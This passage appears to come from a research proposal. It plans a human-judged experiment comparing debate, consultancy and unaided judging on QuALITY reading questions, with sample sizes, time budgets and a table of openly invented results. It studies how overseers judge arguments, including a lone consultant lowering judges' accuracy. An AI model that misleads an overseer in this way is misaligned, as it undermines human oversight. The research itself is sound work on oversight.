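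Two more cells should measure the unaided baseline, one for each restriction. This brings the total to 3,000 judgments, about seven times as many as Michael and colleagues collected. Thirty people could make these judgments if each judged one question on each of 100 stories. QuALITY has enough stories for this, with 285 from Project Gutenberg. At six minutes per judgment, the judging would take about 300 hours, plus the work of recording the debates.

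The calculation optimistically treats every judgment as independent. Michael and colleagues' two best judges made no mistakes in the 36 human debates they judged between them, so the result could depend heavily on who judged what. Each judge should therefore rotate through every cell, as judges did in Parrish and colleagues' first study.

The table gives some possible results, with invented figures, and what each would suggest.

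| Timed judge: unaided, consultancy, debate | Hidden-text judge: unaided, consultancy, debate | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, 70%, 80% | 50%, 75%, 85% | An opponent helps under both restrictions |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 50%, 75%, 85% | An opponent helps only when the judge cannot look at the story |
| 70%, 60%, 70% | 50%, 75%, 85% | With a timed judge, an opponent only prevents the harm that a lone consultant does |
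| 70%, 70%, 80% | 50%, 80%, 80% | An opponent mainly helps the judge to search the story |
| 70%, 70%, 70% | 50%, 80%, 80% | Michael and colleagues' result was chance, or it depended on something that recordings lack |

The results for unaided judges matter most if debate beats consultancy by ten points under both restrictions, because the consultants may have made the timed judges less accurate without debate having helped them. In that case, an overseer who can see the evidence would do just as well without help as with debate.

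Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. With 500 judgments per cell, the margin of error on D is about seven points either way, so even if the estimate were zero, debate's advantage could still be several points larger under one restriction than under the other.

The choice of time limit could also determine the result. With a five-minute limit, timed judges might reach 75% accuracy without help, while hidden-text judges start at about 50%, so the experiment would compare a small gap with a large one. Researchers could shorten the limit until the timed judges' unaided accuracy was close to that of the hidden-text judges, then repeat the experiment with a longer limit. If debate's advantage over consultancy changed as much between the two time limits as between the timed and hidden-text judges, the size of the gap would probably matter more than whether a time limit or a hidden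 text caused it.
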